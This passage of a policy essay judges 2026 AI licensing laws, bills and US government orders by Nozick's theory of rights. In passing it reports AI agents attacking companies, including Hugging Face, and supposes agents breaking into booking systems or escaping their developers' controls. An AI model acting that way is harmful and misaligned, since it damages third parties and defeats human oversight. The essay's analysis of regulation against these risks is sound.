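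The White House played down the idea. But on June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling them for everyone. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), the technology policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer describe reports that the company would need a special licence to distribute the models abroad. Public access to Fable returned some weeks later, with tighter restrictions.

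Libertarians' main objections are that licensing punishes harmless people, restricts speech, requires knowledge that regulators don't have, protects large companies from competitors, and gives officials a weapon against firms they dislike.

### Punishing people who have hurt nobody

Barnett, the legal scholar who rejected Nozick's principle of compensation, later defended a "presumption of liberty", under which a government has to justify any restriction on people's freedom. Licensing instead requires developers to justify releasing their models. Suppose a developer finishes a safe model in March and releases it at once, although its licence would not have come through until June. The developer has to pay a fine even though it has hurt nobody, which makes the licensing requirement a prohibition in Nozick's sense.

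Waiting for the licence would also have been expensive. Willison (2026) quotes an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, who points out that developers recoup much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If the model would have earned $500 million a month for six months and very little after that, a three-month wait would have cost the developer $1.5 billion, half of what it could have made.

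Evidence can overcome a presumption, though. Pilots need licences, even though many unlicensed people would land safely, because passengers can't wait to find out which pilots are competent. If an untested model puts strangers in similar danger, the government has a similar reason to require a licence before its release. This argument depends on the danger being real, so it could support licences for a few very capable models but not for every program that uses AI.

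### When may an American court stop a publication?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a legal bar on publishing something that no court has yet found unlawful.

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's newspaper had accused officials in Minneapolis of protecting gangsters, and a judge shut it down under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publications. The Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four. It held that the state could not stop Near from publishing, though anyone he libelled could sue him afterwards. The Court mentioned a few exceptions, such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

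In 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers now often treat his phrase as the test for a prior restraint.

In 1979, the US government persuaded a judge to block a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could result in a nuclear war, and that freedom of the press would be of no use to the people killed. Uncompensable harm is so important in Nozick's theory for a similar reason, since nobody could sue the magazine after such a war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed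 the decision.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a law classifying AI research as secret would face Stewart's test, and that a court would want hard evidence of the danger. They wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated destructive power comparable to a hydrogen bomb's. AI agents have since attacked real companies, but the damage was far smaller.

### Are code, weights and answers speech?

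In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be speech, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision does not bind other courts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's challenge, still relies on the principle that "code is speech".

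Mark and Scher think this principle probably protects the programs that developers use to train models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They doubt that it protects a model's weights, because these are numbers whose function is to instruct a machine, and nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks.

People disagree about whether an AI model's answers are speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that they are expression and that readers have a right to receive them. He relies partly on a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to tell the post office they wanted foreign political propaganda before it would deliver any. The readers' rights were enough to decide the case, regardless of who wrote the propaganda. Barthold adds that AI companies choose training data and set limits on what their models may say, much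 as editors do for newspapers. He warns that if the answers are not speech, a government could order every chatbot to stay silent about Gaza or the horrors of slavery.

A mother sued the company behind a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character after her son talked to it and then killed himself. The defendants asked for the lawsuit to be dismissed on free speech grounds. The judge, one of the first to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech, refused and said they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. The case later settled, so it established no rule.

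The law professor Peter Salib, whom Mark and Scher cite, gives a fuller argument for the same doubt. He argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with a right to free speech is speaking, because the user is only asking, the company doesn't know what the answer will be, and the chatbot is not a person with rights. This seems right about some answers, but less so when a woman uses a chatbot to draft a pamphlet she already had in mind. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text like hers as the user's own speech.

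The lawyer Preston Byrne takes the broadest view, arguing in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026) that developing software is generally protected expression in America unless the developer intends to commit or assist a crime. He was replying to Amodei, who had compared outside evaluators at AI companies to supervisors who work inside banks. Byrne thinks the comparison fails because people have a constitutional right to speak but not to commit accounting fraud.

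Byrne's view is hard to accept for AI agents. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records does so by producing text, but so does a person who breaks in by typing a stolen password, and he can't defend himself by saying he was expressing an opinion. A test of whether a model attacks computers therefore mainly tests what it does. A test of whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon is closer to censorship, and a government would need a stronger justification for it.

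Even if models are speech, licensing them may be lawful. American courts have allowed some licensing of speech if the authority applies clear standards, decides promptly, has to justify any refusal and lets applicants appeal to a court. Mark and Scher think a licensing law for AI could meet these conditions. They also think judges would accept preventing biological attacks as a strong enough reason to restrict a model, though some judges might find the danger of losing control of AI too speculative. Courts would have more trouble approving anything like the June order because, according to Londoño's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

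A complete victory for Byrne might also backfire. In June he argued that a chatbot's user is both speaker and listener, so Congress probably can't control how ordinary people use chatbots. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi predicts that a government unable to restrict the use of a powerful model would instead stop companies from training it.

### Can regulators tell which models are dangerous?

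Thierer's best-known book, *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. In an article on Encode's website, he describes the American approach to computing as "much more ex-post and responsive", meaning that the law acts after something has gone wrong.

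An important libertarian objection is that officials know too little to act before a model's release. A drug company tests a particular dose on patients with a particular disease, but a general AI model has countless uses, and customers can connect it to tools that its developer never tried. Carpenter (2024) says FDA-style approval fits frontier AI badly, partly because the product is so hard to define and partly because the harms may be too uncertain for anyone to assign them probabilities. Chilson thinks that government approval would create "a false sense of security".

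People can also die when regulators are too cautious. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), Chilson and Thierer use the example of propranolol, an early beta blocker. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. They cite estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved drug kills somebody, but rarely when patients die waiting for approval, so officials have a reason to wait too long.

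If we judge by lives alone, a review, like a pause, is worthwhile only if it prevents more deaths than the delay causes. A regulator probably couldn't tell whether a review would do that.

But nobody else, including the developer, could tell which models are dangerous either. If nobody can tell, releasing a very powerful model is a gamble with other people's lives. Waiting for harm before making rules works well when the harm is small enough to learn from and the company can pay for it. Carmakers learned a great deal from crashes, but after an extinction nobody would be left to write better rules.

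Regulators can also catch some dangers without foreseeing all of them. When a model went beyond the limits of the British government's hacking test, the testers learned something useful before anybody deployed that model without safeguards. Timing is a harder problem for supporters of licensing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a licence required only at release would have come too late. The approval system that Mark and Scher describe would also cover training, which would protect the public earlier but interfere with far more work that never hurts anyone.

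### Who gains from a licence?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company that already has a licence benefits when its rivals can't get one. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

If an approval cost $50 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on it. A start-up that had raised $50 million would have no money left to build a model. Chilson and Thierer expect university laboratories and open-source developers to suffer in the same way.

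David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Tosin Akintola, writing for Reason in November, called Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing anticompetitive. The proposal would let the government block models that posed an "unacceptable risk", a term Amodei didn't define.

These critics may be right about the companies' interests but wrong about the danger, since companies can profit from fear of a danger that is real. A government could also reduce the burden on small companies by requiring licences only for the most capable models. Training one of these already costs so much that another $50 million would keep out few serious competitors. This approach will work less well if training gets cheap, because the government would then have to choose between licensing start-ups and exempting models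 as dangerous as the ones it licenses.

Nozick's more radical answer to regulatory capture was to take away the state's power to enrich some people at the expense of others. He argued that rich people seek political power in order to use it this way, and would otherwise have little reason to seek it (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, p. 272). But companies would still have reason to capture a licensing authority even if it only stopped dangerous models. If people have a right to that protection, they can't abolish the authority just to keep companies from lobbying it.

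### What officials can do with the power to refuse

In 2026 libertarians had a real example of how a government might abuse such a power. Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the EFF in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, explain that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The government then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred federal agencies and their contractors from doing business with it. A court temporarily blocked these sanctions, and in August, according to Reason, a judge found that the clampdown violated the First Amendment.

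The government issued its June order against Fable and Mythos during this dispute, saying it feared that people would use the models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Noble and McSherry reply that other companies had models with similar abilities and faced no export controls. They don't claim to know whether the order was another punishment or just bad security policy, and the difficulty of telling is a reason to want public standards.

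Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. Testing was officially voluntary, but companies could see what might happen to one that displeased the White House. The James Madison Institute compares this to China, where a registry of algorithms began as a light requirement for products already in use, but officials later began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them politically. An American official who can delay a company's main product for three months can censor it informally, by mentioning in a friendly conversation about the application that the president disliked some of the chatbot's answers.

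Defenders of licensing can reply that this is a case against secret and unlimited power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, under clear rules. Without such a law, the government would still be tempted to improvise. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that companies can leave voluntary testing whenever they like, and the government may then use whatever other powers it has. Amodei also asked for a well-defined process that would prevent arbitrary decisions, although Akintola thinks Amodei has forgotten how the government treated his company.

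In June, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will, which made it harder to rely on good rules. If Congress created a commission to license AI models, its members would know that the president could fire them for refusing to punish his enemies. Courts could still overturn an unfair refusal of a license, but a developer whose model will be out of date in ten months may not be able to wait for a ruling.

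### Would Nozick require a licence?

Nozick's dominant protective agency does something much like licensing. It judges the methods other people use to identify and punish criminals, and Nozick expected it to publish a list of the methods it considered fair and reliable (pp. 101–103). An independent who used an unlisted method against one of the agency's clients would risk punishment, even if the method was excellent.

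Nozick justified this with a rule about what people must find out before they act. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless a certain condition holds, he may not do it until he has checked, from the "best feasible position" for finding out, that the condition holds (p. 106). Someone who hangs a suspected murderer without looking at the evidence therefore acts wrongly even if the suspect is guilty. Nozick was writing about punishment, but the rule can be extended to AI. If releasing a model that attacks strangers would violate their rights, a developer may not release a model until it has checked for that tendency as carefully as it can.

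This rule demands less than Hassett's phrase "proven safe". The builders of the first aircraft could not prove that it was safe, but they could check that the wings were firmly attached. The rule also requires the developer to test its model but not to get permission. Nozick thought everyone had the same right to defend himself against unreliable methods, and that the agency differed only in its power to enforce its judgement. On this view, a government could demand to see a developer's test results and stop a release if the tests were poor, but it could not treat a careful developer as a wrongdoer merely because an official had not yet approved the release.

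The comparison with punishment also has limits, because punishment always crosses someone's boundary, while releasing a model that sorts holiday photographs does not. Nozick's rule therefore does not support licensing all AI. It much more plausibly supports licensing models similar to those that have already broken into other people's computers.

The government may not be convinced that a safe model is safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick never considered what the dominant agency owes to a rival that is reliable but can't prove it well enough to stay in business. A developer that lost $1.5 billion waiting for approval of a harmless model would have the same complaint as that rival, and would usually receive nothing under the principle of compensation.

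Nozick's theory gives no special protection to speech. People may publish things for the same reason they may paint their houses, which is that neither crosses anyone else's boundary. So it would matter to him whether a model hurts people without anyone else deciding to misuse it, not whether its weights are more like a novel or a machine. The dangers of regulatory capture and political revenge would worry him more, since he wanted a state too limited to hand out favours. These dangers are reasons to distrust the people who issue licences, but they don't give a developer the right to endanger anyone.

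### Libertarians who accept some checks

Many of these critics would accept some rules about dangerous models. Chilson and Thierer responded to the June order by asking Congress for a "balanced statutory framework" with clear standards, under civilian control. They had already supported voluntary testing and early access to powerful models for people who defend computer networks. Londoño dislikes the FDA's approach but concedes that a formal process would at least provide reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them. Noble and McSherry accept that the real dangers of AI-assisted hacking may eventually justify limited regulation. All of them would still object to a rule that made every new model illegal until an official approved it.

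Ball has worked out an alternative in more detail. He helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, and as recently as December 2025 he told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he argued that the administration's supposedly voluntary testing had become compulsory approval, and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

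Ball takes catastrophic risks seriously, but he wants the government to regulate companies instead of individual models. He had defended this position a year earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025). SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* describes his plan. Each large developer would publish a safety framework, and private auditors would check whether the developer followed it, including when it used AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants, but would not review the models itself. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the plan, though he said the views were his own.

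Ball's plan avoids several of the libertarian objections. Developers would not have to wait for an official's approval before each release, and a president who disliked a chatbot's answers could not hold up its release by delaying an application. Ball thinks the plan would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment, since the rules would apply to how a company manages danger rather than to what its models say. He also worries about reserving the best models for a hundred approved companies, because those companies are already among the most powerful.

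The obvious weakness is that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to a group of proposals that includes Ball's. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate their investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that soon became nearly worthless. An AI auditor could likewise lose most of its income if it failed its largest customer's model. Good auditors would also be scarce, since anyone able to inspect a frontier model could earn far more by building one.

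A follower of Nozick could support Ball's auditors if the people at risk, or an agency acting for them, had some say in choosing the auditors. An auditor who works only for the developer is a little like Nozick's independent, who vouches for the reliability of his own method of deciding guilt.

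## Which AI laws and proposals could a follower of Nozick accept?

Ball's audits and FDA-style approval would restrict developers in very different ways, so a follower of Nozick can't simply accept or reject AI regulation as a whole. Nozick left no checklist for judging laws, but his theory suggests five questions to ask about any measure:

1. Crossing: does it target acts that cross people's boundaries or risk doing so?
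2. Risk: is the danger serious enough to justify force?
3. Freedom: does it leave people free to act where paying compensation afterwards would be enough?
4. Compensation: does it compensate the people it disadvantages?
5. Authority: could individuals have handed this power over to whoever uses it?

A law against AI agents that break into hospital computers passes the first test, but a law to protect illustrators from competition fails it. The second test is the hardest to apply because Nozick never found a threshold. The fifth test matters because Nozick thinks a government has only the rights that individuals hand over to it.

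A follower of Nozick can accept a measure only if it passes all five tests. A law may contain several measures, so a follower can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

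Neither law forbids anyone to build or release a model. But a company that refuses to publish its plan must pay a penalty, so a follower of Nozick would ask what gives anyone the right to demand publication. The best answer draws on what Nozick wrote about punishment. On page 102 he held that a person has a right to be shown that the system of justice others apply to him is reliable and fair, and may resist if nobody shows him. If someone may demand this evidence from people who are about to punish him, he can plausibly demand similar evidence from a company that is about to put his life at serious risk. He could also ask an agency to demand it for him. A developer whose models endanger nobody would not owe him such evidence.

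The laws address the right kind of harm, but they leave out many cases. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the harm must come from a single incident. A model that killed one person in each of 60 separate accidents would not meet this definition, although it would have crossed 60 people's boundaries.

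The state laws also generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, or if a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. If an engineer happened to catch an agent a minute before it shut down a city's power, and the agent had deceived nobody, the developer might not have to report it. Yet near misses like this are some of the best evidence of danger the public could get.

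The state laws carry small penalties, capped at a total of between $1 million and $3 million according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. If hiding an incident for 90 days protected $20 million in sales, a $1 million fine would not deter a company even if the state was certain to find out. A federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $90 million for one violation over the same period. Nozick's reasoning about offenders who escape punishment supports the larger fine.

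Voluntary disclosure can leave out important evidence. According to Reason, the research institute METR assessed Anthropic's use of AI in the company's own research in November and said Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the redactions. A follower of Nozick could support letting an auditor see the evidence on the public's behalf without publishing it, which would respect trade secrets.

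The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who examines a company's computers against its will enters an area that its owners' rights protect, so requiring an audit needs a stronger justification than requiring a company to publish a plan. The danger from the most capable models probably provides one. Developers would not need compensation, because even a $5 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue only 1% of that revenue, which would leave nobody worse off than people normally are.

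The federal government wants audits sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The case for Illinois's audits also applies to the federal ones, but a follower of Nozick would want to know what happens to a developer that misses the deadline and who authorised any penalty.

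### Three bills before Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The power to block a model resembles the dominant protective agency's power to stop unreliable punishers. Clients can give the agency that power because each of them may defend himself. But the agency would publish a list of the methods it accepted, so a follower of Nozick might want the FRONTIER Act to set clearer standards, as long as developers could use another method if they showed it was just as safe.

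The version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

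Nozick ended his book with a "framework for utopia" in which people choose among communities with different rules. States with different AI laws fit this framework only partly, because most Californians were born in California or moved there for reasons other than its laws, and a model released in Utah can hurt people in California. Letting states differ is useful mainly because people can compare the results of different laws, but it doesn't show that any of those laws respects rights.

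Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, his office calls its rules "commonsense" oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. The act is a licensing law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Nozick's theory lets people at risk demand tests, but it does not let them require developers to get permission. The bill therefore fails the authority test unless the government promptly approves every model that passes adequate tests.

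Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 and later a discussion draft. The proposal contains at least four kinds of measures, which a follower of Nozick should judge separately.

A follower of Nozick could most easily accept laws that make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to find a cheap flight, and it breaks into an airline's booking system and does $3 million of damage. The traveller did nothing wrong and could not have paid for the damage. Making the developer pay recognizes the airline's boundary and leaves the developer free to sell the agent. Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the developer owns, but compulsory insurance could help.

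The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards before the companies used or released them. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release. But a permanent official is a bigger intrusion than an annual audit. A man who stores dynamite in his shed may have to let his neighbours' agent inspect it, but the inspections should end once the dynamite is gone. Likewise, evaluators would have no reason to stay at a company that had stopped building dangerous models.

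The third measure is emergency authority to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Such a power is close to ordinary self-defence. It would be available almost as soon as the bill passed, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin.

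A blocking order could still leave a few people worse off than people normally are, such as an older researcher with no other marketable skill. The published descriptions of the three proposals mention no payments to such people. Congress could compensate them cheaply, because few would have a claim.

### Limits on how fast AI may improve

The fourth kind of measure in the SAFE AI Act concerns the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to build a model, such as computing power. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

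Suppose a rule limits AI models to a 10% improvement every three months on some measure of ability, and a company finds a training method that gives 30%. The better model is on the company's own machines and has hurt nobody. Stopping the company because of what it might later do with the model is like attacking a neighbour because his army is growing, which Nozick did not allow. The same objection applies to a limit on how many chips a company may use.

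The rule about human oversight is easier to defend. If AI systems design, train and start their own successors without anyone checking them, a dangerous model could begin to act without any further human decision. That is more like the weapon on a countdown than the growing army. A company that kept people in charge of each step could improve its models as fast as it liked, provided those people could understand what they were approving.

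KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on December 7 that would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure that emergency shutdown plans exist. A follower of Nozick could readily support the shutdown plans, which are like requiring a blasting company to have a way to stop the fuse. Whether they could accept the moratorium depends on what counts as self-improving. The reasoning about the countdown may justify a moratorium that covers only systems that can build and run successors unsupervised. But if it also covers every programmer who uses an AI model to write training code, it would stop a great deal of harmless work at every leading lab.

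### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

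The Commerce Department could not block the model by itself. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. He sees the draft as the work of a company that has suffered from a capricious government and now wants to protect itself.

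A follower of Nozick would like this part of the draft because it requires evidence from the people who want to use force. But the conditions are too strict even for him. The risk must be to more than 50 people, so the government could not block a model that was certain to kill exactly 50. Each of those people has a right not to be killed, regardless of how many others are at risk.

"Imminent" is also the wrong test, since Nozick's concern is whether somebody still has to decide to do wrong, not how soon the harm will come. If a model has a hidden flaw that will probably lead it to attack hospitals in three years, the attack is not imminent, but nobody needs to make another wrong decision for it to happen.

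The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Nozick's theory supports a different objection, that users' losses are no reason to let a model keep running if its operation violates people's rights, just as customers' losses are no reason to let a dealer in stolen goods stay in business.

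The draft's worst feature, on Nozick's view, is that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If a woman in Nevada could prove to a state judge that a model was likely to kill her, the judge could not suspend it, and she would lose a means of defending herself that she had never agreed to give up. After the criticism, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

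### What the government did in June 2026

On June 2 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system of early access. Developers could let the government examine a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or any other permit for releasing a model. A follower of Nozick has no objection to this system, since developers would take part by choice.

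Ten days later, before that system was due, the government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order was a letter from the Commerce Department. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

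The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. US rules can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter an escalation in the use of these controls.

Two weeks after the letter, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 a few days later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

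Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, but did not order it to (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). This was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 organisations, though it said it did not want government-controlled access to become normal. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the administration had lifted the restrictions by July 8 and that OpenAI planned a public release for the next day. A White House official said OpenAI had not received a "green light" because it didn't need one (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

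The letter to Anthropic fails most of the five tests. It restricted access by nationality rather than conduct, so a Canadian engineer who wanted to fix a hospital's software would lose access, while an American criminal could keep his subscription. The risk may have been serious, but the government did not show Anthropic that it was, and Nozick thought people could resist a procedure that nobody had shown to be reliable. No individual has the right to stop a stranger from using a third person's product without saying why, so nobody could have given that right to the Commerce Department. The compensation test is the only one the letter satisfies easily, because losing a chatbot for a few weeks leaves hardly anyone disadvantaged in Nozick's sense.

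The request to OpenAI is harder to judge because, for Nozick, consent makes almost anything permissible. In an earlier essay, *Coercion* (1969), he distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal leaves a person worse off than he would be in the normal course of events. If OpenAI could safely have refused the request, it was not a threat. But the government had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks before, and OpenAI had reason to wonder what would happen if it said no. Londoño (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. As long as that is true, it will be difficult to tell whether any developer's cooperation is voluntary.

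### How the measures compare

The table treats the measures in the SAFE AI Act separately. "Unclear" means the answer depends on the measure's details or on how officials use it.

| Measure | Kind of restriction | Crossing | Risk | Freedom | Compensation | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
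| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation and power to block | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| SAFE AI Act: liability | Payment for harm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| SAFE AI Act: evaluators | Inspection inside companies | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
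| SAFE AI Act: emergency orders | Halting a model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| SAFE AI Act: human oversight | Limit on automated research | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| SAFE AI Act: growth limits | Limit on capabilities or inputs | Fail | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Anthropic's draft | Blocking by court order, with limits on states | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| California moratorium bill | Temporary ban | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
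| Executive order of June 2 | Voluntary early access | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Letter to Anthropic | Ban on foreign users | Fail | Unclear | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Request to OpenAI | Limited release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Pass | Unclear |

The failures on compensation are the easiest to fix, because Congress could add payments without changing anything else. Anthropic's draft would also pass the authority test if it did not interfere with state courts. But payments would not make the growth limits acceptable, because those limits restrain companies whose work may not endanger anyone.

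### Where an anarchist and a threshold theorist would disagree

An anarchist like Rothbard would reject nearly everything in the table. In his view a state has no authority to pass these laws, because its people never agreed to be governed by it. He would regard a compulsory safety report as an attack on a company that has not attacked anyone. He could accept the principle behind the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, because he favoured strict liability for injuries, but he would want private courts to enforce it. He could also accept force against an attack that had begun. If a company's AI agents were breaking into a stranger's computers, the stranger or anyone he hired could shut them down without waiting for the Commerce Department.

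A threshold theorist believes that rights normally may not be violated, whatever good would result, but may be when enough lives are at stake. Nozick left open whether he agreed. Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such threshold seems arbitrary. If it is set at 1,000 lives, a government may not harm an innocent person to save 999 people but may do so to save 1,000.

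Suppose that releasing a certain model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, spread evenly over the world, even if nobody misuses it. An anarchist would wait for an overt act. A follower of Nozick would look at the risk to each person, which is about 1 in 8 million, less than the risk to Jones from the Sunday drive, and might have trouble explaining why anyone could forbid the release. A threshold theorist would look at the total of 1,000 expected deaths and could forbid the release even if the developer was violating nobody's rights.

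A threshold theorist could support growth limits, and even the MONITOR Act's licences, if the danger was great enough and milder measures would not work. He would dislike Anthropic's draft because it requires the danger to be imminent and doesn't tell the court to count the lives that a blocking order might save. He might even approve of the letter to Anthropic if the government had good evidence that the models would soon help someone cause a disaster. But he would need to see that evidence, because a government has a reason to announce an emergency if doing so lets it set rights aside.
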